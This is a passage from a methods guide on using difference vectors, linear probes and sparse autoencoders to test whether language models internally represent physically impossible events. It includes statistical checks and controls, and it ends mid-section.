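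up to a scaling factor. Here Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is a table of how the dimensions vary together within each class, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a number that the researcher chooses. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, as in the example. A very large λ gives back the plain difference. For truth and sentiment, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best corrected directions ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time. The plain difference managed only 60–89%.

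The corrected direction should lose some of its advantage in a physics test that uses minimal pairs. Sadeghi and Becker compared examples drawn at random, where every difference in topic counts as noise. The two members of a minimal pair share a topic, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that taking differences within pairs cancels whatever the members share. Comparing projections within a pair has the same effect.

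Other comparisons have found smaller gaps. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of detecting and steering concepts, found that difference vectors and trained probes did not differ significantly at detecting concepts in text. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two methods gave almost the same direction for compassion, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 or 0.99 depending on the model (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). One of the models separated honesty less clearly, and its two honesty directions had a similarity of 0.80.

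A probe's flexibility is a disadvantage when there are few sentences. Seventy pairs contain 140 sentences, while a hidden state in a model of a few billion parameters has thousands of dimensions. With more dimensions than sentences, a linear classifier can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. High accuracy on the training sentences is therefore not evidence that the hidden states represent impossibility. Researchers limit the problem by penalising large weights, but they must then choose the size of the penalty.

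Trained probe directions also tend to be less stable than difference vectors. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) divided the topics in its data into halves and used both methods to compute a direction from each half. With English sentences and one small model, the two difference vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.86, while the two probes had a similarity of 0.52. For Yoruba, neither method gave a stable direction in that model, with similarities of 0.11 and −0.02. An experimenter can run the same check on Hu's items by splitting them into two groups of 35. If the two difference vectors have a low similarity, their average is not worth using in other tests.

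The two methods also measure slightly different things. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls a probe's direction a filter, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read. It calls the difference of averages a pattern, the direction in which hidden states move when the concept changes. A filter may give weight to a dimension unrelated to the concept only because that dimension helps cancel noise in another.

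A probe's weights, or filter, can point in a very different direction from the pattern they imply. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the two for 150 probes that predicted whether a model could solve a task. The implied patterns were almost identical to the difference vector, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The weights had a cosine similarity to the patterns of only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

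For a physics test, the difference vector is the better main measure. It is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data, so a good score on new sentences is easier to interpret. It is also the more natural choice for later steering experiments, since Sadeghi and Becker found that the directions that best changed a model's output were closer to the difference vector than the best probes were. A low score is harder to interpret, because noise may have hidden a distinction that a probe would find. If the difference vector fails on support, for example, the experimenter should train a probe before concluding that the model doesn't represent floating bricks as impossible.

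### Looking for a ready-made feature

Difference vectors and probes both begin with labels that people have assigned. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

*h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ*

Each *f* is a direction in the dictionary, called a feature, each *a* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant vector. For any one token, nearly every *a* is zero. Researchers train the autoencoder on hidden states from ordinary text and then look at which sentences activate each feature.

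The autoencoder is useful for a physics test because it is trained without labels for modal categories. If one feature were active for vanishing bricks, frozen cakes and marbles in windowpanes, but not for merely unusual events, the distinction could hardly come from the experimenter's labels. One could also read the other texts that activate the feature. If they included ghost stories, that would suggest the feature represents fantasy.

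An experimenter still needs labels to find the right feature among thousands. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a standard procedure. The procedure converts the hidden state at the last token of each text into feature strengths, keeps the few features whose average strength differs most between the two classes, and trains a probe on those. With only 70 pairs, this search can easily find a feature that separates the classes by luck. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 features unrelated to impossibility, and each ranks the two sentences of a pair correctly half the time. The best of them will typically get about 51 of the 70 pairs right, or 73%. It would still get only about half of new pairs right, so the experimenter must keep some pairs out of the search to test the chosen features.

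The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that a larger dictionary may add concepts that a smaller one lacked, and may also contain narrower features that combine several concepts. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for impossible events, while a larger one might have separate features for impossible cooking and impossible movement. Not finding a general feature in one dictionary would therefore be weak evidence that the model has no general representation.

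*AxBench* found that ordinary sparse autoencoder features were significantly worse at detecting concepts than difference vectors or trained probes, although a variant that used labels to select features came close. Sparse features are therefore a poor basis for the main score. They are more useful afterwards, for finding out what else a successful difference vector might contain.

### Seventy items with no types

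None of these methods can make up for a shortage of suitable sentences. Hu and colleagues required their impossible events to break a physical constraint but did not record which one. Their printed examples include a cake in a freezer and a drink on a fire, which concern heat, and a leaf that smashes a pumpkin, which concerns the strength of materials. Lepori and colleagues illustrate their method with a bridge built out of soup, which also concerns materials. Averaging over such items gives one direction for all of them, and nobody has reported how much each physical principle contributes to it.

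The items also all describe someone trying to do an everyday job with an unsuitable tool, material or place. A vector computed from them could partly represent "this will not do the job" instead of "this breaks a law of nature". Both descriptions fit baking a cake in a freezer, but only the second fits a marble passing through a windowpane, since nobody is using the windowpane for anything.

Goulding's sentences partly answer this worry. Being born with wings involves no tool, so a vector that works on that sentence must capture something broader. But those sentences move from physics to other domains, such as biology, and the remaining test sets contain only broken selectional restrictions. None of the test sets measures whether a vector computed from violations of one physical principle also works for another.

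Li and Kim ran the equivalent check for grammar. They took 40 sets of sentences, each built around one kind of grammatical contrast, computed a direction from each set, and tested each direction on all 40 sets. They counted a test as a success if accuracy was reliably higher than with shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. At the final punctuation mark, the share of successful tests ranged from 8% in the smallest model (14 million parameters) to 94% in Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Excluding tests within the same broad grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about 2 points on average, so the directions were not limited to one kind of error. Accuracy was still about 7 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena.

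A grid of this kind for physics would have a row for each principle used to compute a direction and a column for each principle used to test it. Good scores throughout the grid would suggest a general representation of physical impossibility, while good scores only where the two principles match would suggest a collection of separate rules. Hu's items cannot fill the grid, because some principles may have only a few items and others none.

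## Running the test on each kind of violation

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have sorted physics sentences by violation type, run them through a language model, and scored each type with modal difference vectors. Several studies from 2026 come close, but each lacks a different part of the test.

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) has nearly the right contrasts. It covers 15 topics, each written as a truth, an ordinary falsehood, an improbable claim, a semantic anomaly and a necessary falsehood. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, a linear probe for impossibility ranked necessary falsehoods above ordinary ones almost without error on topics that were not in the probe's training data. But a necessary falsehood could not be true under any laws of nature, so it is more like the square circle than the marble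 in the windowpane.

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on questions that break formal rules, such as asking for the cotangent of −540°, which has no value. On average, a single mean-difference direction ranked a random unanswerable maths or programming question above a random answerable one 94% of the time. The models still answered many of the unanswerable questions as if nothing were wrong, so hidden states can contain a distinction that a model's answers do not show.

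Video-model researchers have gone furthest in scoring violations by type. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell possible clips from impossible ones. In Meta's V-JEPA 2, accuracy jumped from near 50% to roughly 85–95% about a third of the way through the layers. The pattern was similar for permanence, constancy of shape and continuity. The result may not hold for other clips, since *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports only about 58% for the largest V-JEPA 2 on the newer IntPhys 2 clips. These models process pixels, so neither result shows what a model can learn about physics from text.

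### From vectors to a score for each type

The procedure itself is short:

1. Compute the direction from improbable to impossible, *v*, from Hu and colleagues' 70 items, and choose the layer by cross-validation on the same items. Record both before running any physics sentence.
2. Check that *v* separates the improbable and impossible sentences that Goulding and colleagues wrote. If it fails on those, a low physics score would say nothing about physics.
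3. Run each new sentence through the model by itself and project the hidden state at its full stop onto *v*.
4. Count a pair as correct if the impossible sentence has the larger projection.
5. Calculate the share of correct pairs separately for each violation type.

Choosing the layer on Hu's items before testing the support pairs guards against a false positive. Even if a 40-layer model doesn't represent support at all, its accuracy on the support pairs will vary around 50% from layer to layer, and an experimenter who picks the best layer afterwards will report a success. Hu's items contain nothing about floating bricks, so a layer chosen on them can't have been picked for a chance high score on support. The experimenter should also remove any new heat-flow sentence that resembles one of Hu's, such as one about another cake in a freezer.

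Step 3 includes no instruction to judge the sentence, because instructions can change the result. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that, when a model saw statements alone, a probe trained on one arithmetic task transferred weakly to factual statements. When the model was also instructed to assess truth, the same kind of probe transferred almost perfectly. A prompt can also state the physical rule being tested. In *Pixels to Principles* (2025), a study of models that process both video and text, one prompt explained what to look for in each type of clip, including that a ball should stop at a wooden obstacle instead of passing through it. Hidden states computed after such a prompt may reflect the rule in the prompt rather than what the model learned in training.

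A crossed item, such as the one with the steel ball and the cork, has two impossible sentences and two possible ones. The experimenter compares the average projection of the impossible sentences with that of the possible ones, and counts the four sentences as one item. Treating them as two separate pairs would bring back the effects of individual words that the crossing cancels.

### Winning a pair is not enough

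In the two-dimensional example, where *v* was (1.5, 0.1), the impossible sentence won its pair with a projection of 1.73. Now take a possible sentence from some other item, at (1.2, 1.0):

*1.2 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 = 1.90*

This possible event lies further towards "impossible" than the impossible one does. The pair still counts as correct, because scoring compares each sentence only with its partner. A model could get all 40 solidity pairs right even if every event in which a marble passes through a windowpane lies among the unusual but possible ones.

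How much a correct pair shows depends on the partner sentence and the vector. Suppose that, along the direction from probable to impossible, typical probable sentences project to 0, improbable ones to 3 and impossible ones to 5 (invented numbers), and that a model represents a marble passing through a windowpane as merely improbable, at about 3. If the windowpane sentence were paired with "The marble rolled off the table", at about 0, it would have the higher projection nearly every time. The score would be close to 100%, but it would measure strangeness rather than impossibility.

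The first remedy is to pair the violation with an improbable event, such as the marble and the doughnut, and use the vector from improbable to impossible. Both sentences in the example would then have similar projections, and the windowpane sentence would have the larger one only about half the time. A high score would now mean that the model places the violation further along this vector than a comparably strange possible event, but not necessarily where impossible events usually lie.

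### Turning projections into categories

For that, the experimenter needs a way to classify a single sentence. Lepori and colleagues built one in their third study, although their aim was to predict how people categorise events. They projected each sentence onto three vectors: probable to improbable, improbable to impossible, and impossible to inconceivable. Each sentence then had three numbers, *z* = (*z₁*, *z₂*, *z₃*), and a logistic regression turned these into a predicted share of people choosing each category:

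*p(category c) = exp(w_c · z + b_c) / Σₖ exp(w_k · z + b_k)*

The sum runs over all the categories, so the shares add up to 1. Lepori and colleagues trained the weights *w* and offsets *b* on the proportions of people who gave each answer, instead of on a single correct label. If 60% of people called an event impossible and 40% called it nonsense, they trained the regression to predict that split. They tested the regression with leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting it on all the sentences but one, predicting the answers for that one, and repeating this for every sentence.

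The six printed examples use hidden states from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and judgments that Goulding and colleagues collected from adults. Each number is the predicted or actual share of people who call the event possible.

| Event | Actual share | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
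| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The regression that used sentence probability barely distinguished these events. The one that used difference vectors came close to people's judgments about the cloud but was less accurate for staying awake for five years, though it still predicted that most people would call that event impossible. The difference vectors also did better than sentence probability, principal components and random directions across the full datasets, not just on the six printed examples, and were better at predicting which events would divide people.

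Removing any one of the three vectors made the predictions significantly worse for Hu's sentences, where people had chosen among four categories. Removing one made no significant difference for Goulding's sentences, where people only had to say whether an event was possible. A physics test has to distinguish impossible events from both improbable and inconceivable ones, so it should keep all three vectors.

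The regression gives each violation type a second score, the share of its impossible sentences for which "impossible" is the largest predicted category. With invented numbers, suppose the regression predicts these shares for the marble:

| Ending | Probable | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| …through the doughnut. | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| …through the windowpane. | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

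The windowpane sentence would probably win its pair, since its predicted share for "impossible" is much higher than its partner's. But the regression classes both events as improbable, so the second score would count the windowpane sentence as a failure. The experimenter should also report how often the regression classes the improbable partners as possible. Otherwise, a regression that labelled every sentence about marbles "impossible" would get a perfect score.

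That danger exists because topics shift projections, as in the earlier example of cakes and drinks. If sentences about falling objects lie far along *v* for reasons unrelated to possibility, a regression fitted to kitchen tasks will make wrong predictions about them. Leave-one-out testing on Hu's items wouldn't reveal this problem, because when the regression predicts answers for the cake in the freezer, its training data still include the cake in the oven, the air fryer and the sigh.

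A harder check uses the judgments that the experimenter already collected while norming the physics sentences. The answers to the two norming questions sort the events into categories. An event is inconceivable if people cannot picture it, impossible if they can picture it but say it could not happen, and possible if they can picture it and say it could happen. Likelihood ratings then divide the possible events into probable and improbable. The experimenter can fit the regression to the sentences from nine violation types and predict the answers for the tenth.

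For any violation type whose human judgments helped fit the regression, the regression draws the line between improbable and impossible, not the model, because the fitting moves the line to match those judgments. This is less of a concern for a type left out of the fitting. If a line fitted to permanence, support and the other types also falls in the right place for solidity, the model must arrange solidity sentences in much the same way as the others.

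### Leaving one type out

Hu's items may cover some principles more than others, and a vector that works for heat may not work for vanishing bricks. Once the experimenter has enough sentences of every type, they can compute the vector from the new items instead. With ten types of 40 pairs each, the experimenter computes a vector from the 360 pairs of nine types, tests it on the 40 pairs of the tenth, and repeats this with each type held out in turn. For comparison, the experimenter also computes a vector within each type from some of its pairs and tests it on the rest.

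High accuracy on the omitted types would suggest that the model uses a shared direction for physical impossibility. If vectors worked within each type but not on omitted types, the model might have a separate direction for each type. That result would not rule out a shared direction, however, because a shared direction can transfer poorly.

A small model of the situation shows why. Suppose the difference between an impossible sentence and its partner is the sum of a shared part *s*, which is the same for every type, and a part *u* that belongs to one type:

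*d(t) = s + u(t)*

Let *s* have length 1 and each *u* have length 2, all perpendicular to one another. Suppose random variation between sentences adds Gaussian noise to each pair's difference, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The expected accuracies are below, with a second column for a model that has no shared part.

| Vector computed from | Shared part of length 1 | No shared part |
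| --- | --- | --- |
| The tested type itself | 99% | 98% |
| One other type | 67% | 50% |
| The nine other types | 80% | 50% |
| All ten types, including the tested one | 88% | 74% |

A vector from one type of violation consists mostly of a part specific to that type, which doesn't help with other types. It also contains a shared part, but an experimenter who saw accuracy fall from 99% to 67% on another type might miss this and conclude that the model has separate rules. Averaging the vectors from nine types partly cancels their specific parts, and transfer accuracy rises to 80%.

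In the last row, the types have no shared part, but a vector computed from all ten still gets 74% of pairs right because it contains a little of each type's own direction. Good performance after training on all the types is therefore weak evidence for a shared direction, so the experimenter has to leave the tested type out of training.

Research on truth has found the same patterns in real models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect correct answers on one set of questions usually did little better than guessing on three others. Training on several sets and testing on another improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models, by 23 to 42 percentage points in the results for three of them. On a further set, the original probe scored below chance, although a probe trained on that set was almost perfect. The hidden states contained the information, but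 along a direction nearly perpendicular to the original probe's.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. Most of the probes worked well on the other kinds but failed on lies that a model told to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. They conclude that general and specific directions exist side by side, so a general direction may exist even when probes transfer poorly, and good transfer does not rule out specific ones. They acknowledge that the general direction may be only a mixture of specific ones, as in the last row of the table above.

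Their next experiment would suit physics well. They removed the general directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on what remained. For a single direction *v*, the calculation is

*h′ = h − (h · v / v · v) v*

which subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v*. The new probes still worked on the kind of truth they were trained on, while their accuracy on the others fell towards chance. If the same happened with solidity, the model would have both a general marker for physical impossibility and something specific to objects passing through one another.

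The ordinary angles between the ten vectors are a poor substitute for testing the vectors on new sentences. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that gives more weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most accounted for 98%.

Continuity and solidity overlap, so omitting solidity while keeping continuity may not leave out much. The experimenter should also omit both together.

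The other precaution concerns the words in the sentences. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little without a floor, which is what a simple predictor achieves from the input alone, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could achieve from the full input. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

*share of the gap = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

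When Garg applied a text-only floor to four well-known probing studies, some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others. For the transfer test, the experimenter can set this floor by training a classifier on only the words in nine types of violation and testing it on the tenth. If the classifier scores 0.70 and people score 0.95, a transfer score of 0.80 covers only 40% of the gap between them. Fully crossed items keep the floor for single words at 0.50, since each word occurs equally often in possible and impossible sentences.

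### Reading an invented result

Suppose an experimenter has run the main procedure on ten types of violation, with 40 pairs for each type, and two of the results are as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Violation type | Correct pairs | Accuracy | 95% interval | Probability of a result at least this far from half by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanence | 36 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.96 | About 1 in 5 million |
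| Heat flow | 24 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.74 | 27% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula. With *n* pairs and an accuracy of *p*, the two ends are

*[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)*

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The permanence result is strong because even the lower end of its interval, 0.77, is far above chance. The model therefore usually places a vanishing brick further towards "impossible" than the improbable event paired with it. The regression is still needed to determine whether those sentences lie among the impossible events, and rarity or falsehood could have produced the high score.

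The heat-flow result doesn't settle whether the model represents backwards heat flow as impossible. Guessing would produce a score this far from half about a quarter of the time, but the model's true accuracy could also be 0.74. If the true accuracy were 0.60, the experimenter would need about 200 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

Testing ten types requires a correction for luck. If a model represented none of them and each was tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false success could reach 40%. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Lepori and colleagues used it when testing the effect of removing each vector from their regression. For ten types, the threshold becomes 0.5%, and a type needs at least 30 correct pairs out of 40 instead of 27. Permanence still passes easily. Holm's method is slightly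 less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of the ten probabilities with 0.5%, the next smallest with 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails.

Comparing two types with each other requires a different test from comparing each with guessing. If the model were equally accurate on both types, a difference as large as 36 versus 24 correct pairs would arise by luck about 0.4% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). An experimenter could report this difference as a finding if they had predicted in advance that the model would be more accurate on permanence than on heat flow. If they noticed it only after looking through all ten types, it would not be significant, because ten types allow 45 comparisons and the corrected threshold is about 0.1%.

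All these calculations treat the 40 pairs as independent. If the experimenter wrote ten events and reworded each one four times, the model would probably get most versions of an event right or wrong together, and the true interval would be wider. Even a large collection can leave few test examples in each category once it is divided. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) uses 360 labelled clips covering three principles, but only 72 are left for testing after training and validation, or about 24 for each principle.

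### Ranking the ten spells

There is even less data for testing the graded prediction from McCoy and Ullman's spells. The experimenter writes several plain sentences for each spell, averages their projections, and correlates the model's ranking of the spells with the human ranking. More sentences make each average less noisy, but the correlation still has only ten items, so it must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. A correlation that high requires the squared differences in rank to add up to 58 or less, compared with an average of 165 for a random order.

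People would often miss this threshold, since individuals' correlation with the group's order averaged only 0.54 to 0.69. A model that agreed with the group as well as a typical person did could easily miss it too, so a miss would not show that the model's order differs from a human one. Using 30 spells would lower the threshold to about 0.36, but would require new human rankings for the other 20. Testing more models on the same ten spells wouldn't solve the problem, because every model would face the same few comparisons.

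### Possible outcomes

For each violation type, the experimenter now has a pair score and a predicted category. A type can score well on its pairs and still receive the wrong category, either "improbable" or "inconceivable". "Inconceivable" is a serious possibility because *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* reports that the direction for impossibility partly overlapped the one for semantic anomaly. The table gives the main outcomes, assuming the vector has already passed its check on Goulding's sentences.

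| Outcome | Pair score against improbable partners | Usual predicted category | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible | Well above 50% | Impossible | The hidden states place this violation where people would, unless something that accompanies impossibility explains the score. |
| Merely improbable | Near 50%, or higher | Improbable | The model represents the event as strange. If the pair score is high, it also places the event beyond its partner, but not among impossible events. |
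| Inconceivable | Often above 50% | Inconceivable | The sentences may break a selectional restriction. If raters could picture the events, the model may be treating broken physics as nonsense. |
| Mixed by type | High for some types, near 50% for others | Varies | An overall average would mislead. The model may have learned some principles and not others, or the weaker types may need more pairs or a vector of their own. |

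## Checking that the direction tracks impossibility

In the invented results above, the model got 36 of 40 permanence pairs right. Even if the regression also classes most of the vanishing bricks as impossible, the direction may not track impossibility. An event that breaks a law of nature is usually also strange, false, harder to picture than an ordinary event, and typical of fantasy, and a direction for any of these properties could produce the same scores.

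### Correlations with human ratings

Lepori and colleagues looked for such properties in the last of their four studies. They projected sentences onto the three vectors from their regression and correlated the projections with people's ratings of the same sentences. Some ratings came from Hu and colleagues, whose participants had judged how likely each event was. Most came from Greta Tuckute and colleagues, who had asked people to rate 2,000 short, varied sentences on seven-point scales for qualities such as how easy they are to picture.

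| Vector | Ratings that correlate with it |
| --- | --- |
| Probable to improbable | How likely the event is |
| Improbable to impossible | Several at once: how likely the event is, how easy it is to picture, whether the sentence makes sense and whether it is grammatical |
| Impossible to inconceivable | How easy the event is to picture, and whether the sentence brings physical objects or places to mind |

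The first and third rows are as hoped. Improbable events differ from probable ones mainly in how likely they are, and a reader can picture chilling a drink with fire, which is impossible, but not chilling it with yesterday, which is inconceivable. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may also use imagination to separate the impossible from the inconceivable, an idea nobody had tested. But the physics test depends on the second row, and they acknowledge that the spread of correlations in that row makes its vector hard to interpret.

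The vector may track fewer properties than these correlations suggest. A garbled sentence is hard to picture, senseless and ungrammatical, so a vector that tracked only one of these properties would correlate with all three. Tuckute's sentences also had no modal labels, so the correlations describe how the vector behaves on varied text, not what separates a cake in a freezer from a cake in an air fryer. Still, they mean that an experimenter cannot dismiss any of these properties in advance.

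The physics pairs themselves can give a clearer answer. The experimenter asks people to rate how unlikely, how senseless and how hard to picture each sentence is, and then fits

*Δprojection = β₀ + β₁ Δunlikeliness + β₂ Δsenselessness + β₃ Δdifficulty of picturing*

Each Δ is the impossible sentence's value minus its partner's. The intercept β₀ is the gap the formula predicts for two sentences with identical ratings. In an invented example, the average gap in projection is 3, the impossible sentences are one point harder to picture on average, and each point adds 2 to the gap. If the other ratings match, difficulty of picturing accounts for 2 of the 3, or two-thirds of the gap, and β₀ is 1. The true share could be larger, because noise in a rating makes a regression underestimate that rating's effect.

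### Pairs with nothing impossible in them

The experimenter can also write control pairs that differ in one of these properties but contain no impossible event. If the second sentence in such a pair lies much further than the first along the direction from improbable to impossible, the direction responds to that property.

| Property | Control pair | How a direction for this property would distort the physics scores |
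| --- | --- | --- |
| Oddness | The marble passed through the hoop. / The marble passed through the doughnut. | The strangest possible events would count as impossible. |
| Falsehood | The first person on the Moon was American. / The first person on the Moon was Russian. | Possible events that never happened would count as impossible. |
| Ungrammaticality | The marble rolled off the table. / The marble rolled the off table. | The most awkwardly worded items would score highest, whichever principle they broke. |
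| Unrelated words | A remedy for the illness was found by the patient. / A remedy for the illness was found by the guest. | Scores would drop whenever the impossible ending suited the topic, as water suits a diver. |
| Difficulty of picturing | The beam of sunlight passed through the windowpane. / The beam of neutrinos passed through the windowpane. | Conservation would score high, and floating bricks, which are easy to picture, would score low. |
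| Fictional style | The plumber closed the door. / The wizard closed the door. | Permanence and support would score high, and heat flow would score low. |

A direction for fictional style might produce the invented scores of 0.90 for permanence and 0.60 for heat flow, because things vanish in stories far more often than tea warms up in the snow. An experimenter who got those scores might conclude that the model had learned permanence better than heat flow, when it had only learned what happens in stories.

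With enough control pairs, even a tiny gap will be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more. If impossible sentences lie 3 units beyond their partners on average, falsehood explains little of the physics score when false statements lie 0.3 units beyond true ones, but could explain most of it when that gap is 2.5 units. The comparison is fair only if the control pairs differ in the property they test at least as much as the physics pairs do. The doughnut is only a little stranger than the hoop, for example, so the oddness controls also need more extreme pairs.

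### Removing a competing direction

Grammar researchers have had the same problem, because ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable and hard to understand. In their study of 25 models, Li and Kim developed several checks that a physics test could adopt.

One check reverses the usual pattern, in which violations are less probable. Li and Kim computed a direction from ungrammatical sentences to grammatical ones, but took the ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and the grammatical ones from the least probable fifth. A direction that tracked probability would have pointed the wrong way. Accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any model. For physics, the experimenter would compute the direction from pairs in which the model gives the impossible sentence the higher probability. Hu's 70 items probably contain too few such pairs, so this check would need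 new sentences.

Another check is for overlap with other properties. Li and Kim tested their grammar directions on 26 sets of sentences that contrast something else, such as truth, ease of picturing or the modal categories in Hu's items. About 11% of these tests succeeded, as did about 11% of tests that applied directions from those sets to grammatical contrasts. When a direction from one grammatical contrast was tested on others, 56% succeeded. Ungrammaticality therefore overlaps somewhat with these other properties but is mostly separate from them, which makes it a less likely explanation for a high physics score.

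The most useful check removes the overlap between the direction of interest, θ, and a direction for a competing property, φ. Li and Kim subtracted from θ the part that lies along φ, the same subtraction that Ying and colleagues applied to hidden states. When φ was the average direction of the 26 other sets, or the single direction most similar to θ, the grammar directions worked almost as well as before. When Li and Kim instead removed an average of other grammar directions, accuracy fell to about chance. This drop shows that the subtraction can destroy a real signal, which makes the first result informative.

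An experimenter testing physical violations would use the improbable-to-impossible direction as θ and, for example, a true-to-false direction as φ. If the physics scores stay high after the subtraction, they do not depend on that falsehood direction. If they drop sharply, the result is ambiguous, because φ might itself partly represent impossibility. To reduce that risk, the false statements used to compute φ should all describe things that could have happened.

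### What the words give away

Sometimes a classifier can predict the labels from the text of the sentences alone, without the model's hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned something after the model's training cutoff. A classifier given only the text of the question reached 94.0–95.2%, because questions often mention a year. The hidden states were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or invent an answer. On that task, the probe beat a classifier based on word counts by 7.4 percentage points.

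A tougher comparison uses sentences in which the obvious words mislead. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query requires, then tested them on 220 queries with deceptive surface cues. On the property each query was designed to disguise, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 79%, and three text-only classifiers scored about 62%. One of the three used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed by another neural network to summarise a text's meaning. For physics, embeddings are a demanding baseline but harder to interpret than simple word counts, because the other network may itself represent impossibility.

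Another check is to shuffle the labels, which tests whether a high score could be due to chance. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) trained a probe to recognise the nationality of a persona that a model had adopted. The probe's accuracy was 0.968 with the real labels and 0.499 with shuffled ones, so it was not just fitting random patterns. For a difference vector, the experimenter can swap the two labels in each training pair with 50% probability, recompute the vector and test it on new pairs. Repeating this a thousand times shows how high a score can get by chance.

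However, shuffling cannot distinguish impossibility from any of the six properties in the table, because it breaks the link between the labels and every property of the sentences, including impossibility. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses a more specific control, giving each word a random label and keeping that label wherever the word occurs. A probe that only memorises words can learn these labels as easily as real ones. An experimenter could do the same with the objects in the physics sentences, so that "marble" always gets one label and "brick" another.

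### Holding out whole families

A probe can also succeed by recognising an event from its training data if the test data contains a reworded version. For example, "The marble passed through the windowpane" might be in the training data and "The marble went through the pane of glass" in the test data. Keeping all versions of an event in the same set, either training or test, prevents this.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, followed this rule in a study of the small model Gemma 3 4B. The 85 prompts came from 17 families, each with a puzzling statement, three rewordings of it and a coherent control. In one family, the puzzling statement described a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and the control described a square inside a circle. The model had to classify each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and Lee recorded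 its hidden states just before it answered.

The model chose the expected label for only 47 of the 85 prompts. It called 58 of them paradoxes, including eight of the 17 coherent controls. Its hidden states separated the statements better than its answers did. Lee trained linear probes to tell coherent statements from the rest and tested them on families left out of training. The best probe, at layer 18, had a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so guessing gives 0.50 even though only a fifth of the prompts were coherent. A classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.54, and classifiers that used words or strings of letters scored at most 0.52.

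These baselines make a simple word-based explanation unlikely, but Lee points out that every coherent statement was a control, and every incoherent one was a puzzle or a rewording of a puzzle. The probe might have responded to something the controls shared because of how Lee wrote them, such as plainer phrasing. Crossed physics items, such as the steel ball and the cork, avoid this problem. Lee's prompts also concern contradictions and paradoxes, such as a sentence that calls itself false, not physics.

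A flaw in the choice of sentences can produce a perfect score. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems, with each type drawn from a different benchmark. A probe on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 identified the type with 100% accuracy, but a probe that recognised only the benchmark would have done just as well. The researchers then removed everything in the hidden states that a linear formula could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

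Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation, which goes further than their evidence. Each benchmark supplied exactly one type of reasoning, so removing the benchmark also removed any linear trace of the reasoning type. These data therefore cannot show whether format or reasoning type explains the separation. A physics test would have the same flaw if its impossible sentences came from one collection and its possible sentences from another.

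### The same event in another world

Fiction needs a control of its own, because a story can change what counts as possible. The experimenter can put the same pair of events in an ordinary setting and in a declared fantasy:

- In a house by the sea, the marble passed through the doughnut (or the windowpane).
- In a land where glass is as soft as mist, the marble passed through the doughnut (or the windowpane).

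The four sentences separate three explanations. These invented projections show the pattern that each would produce.

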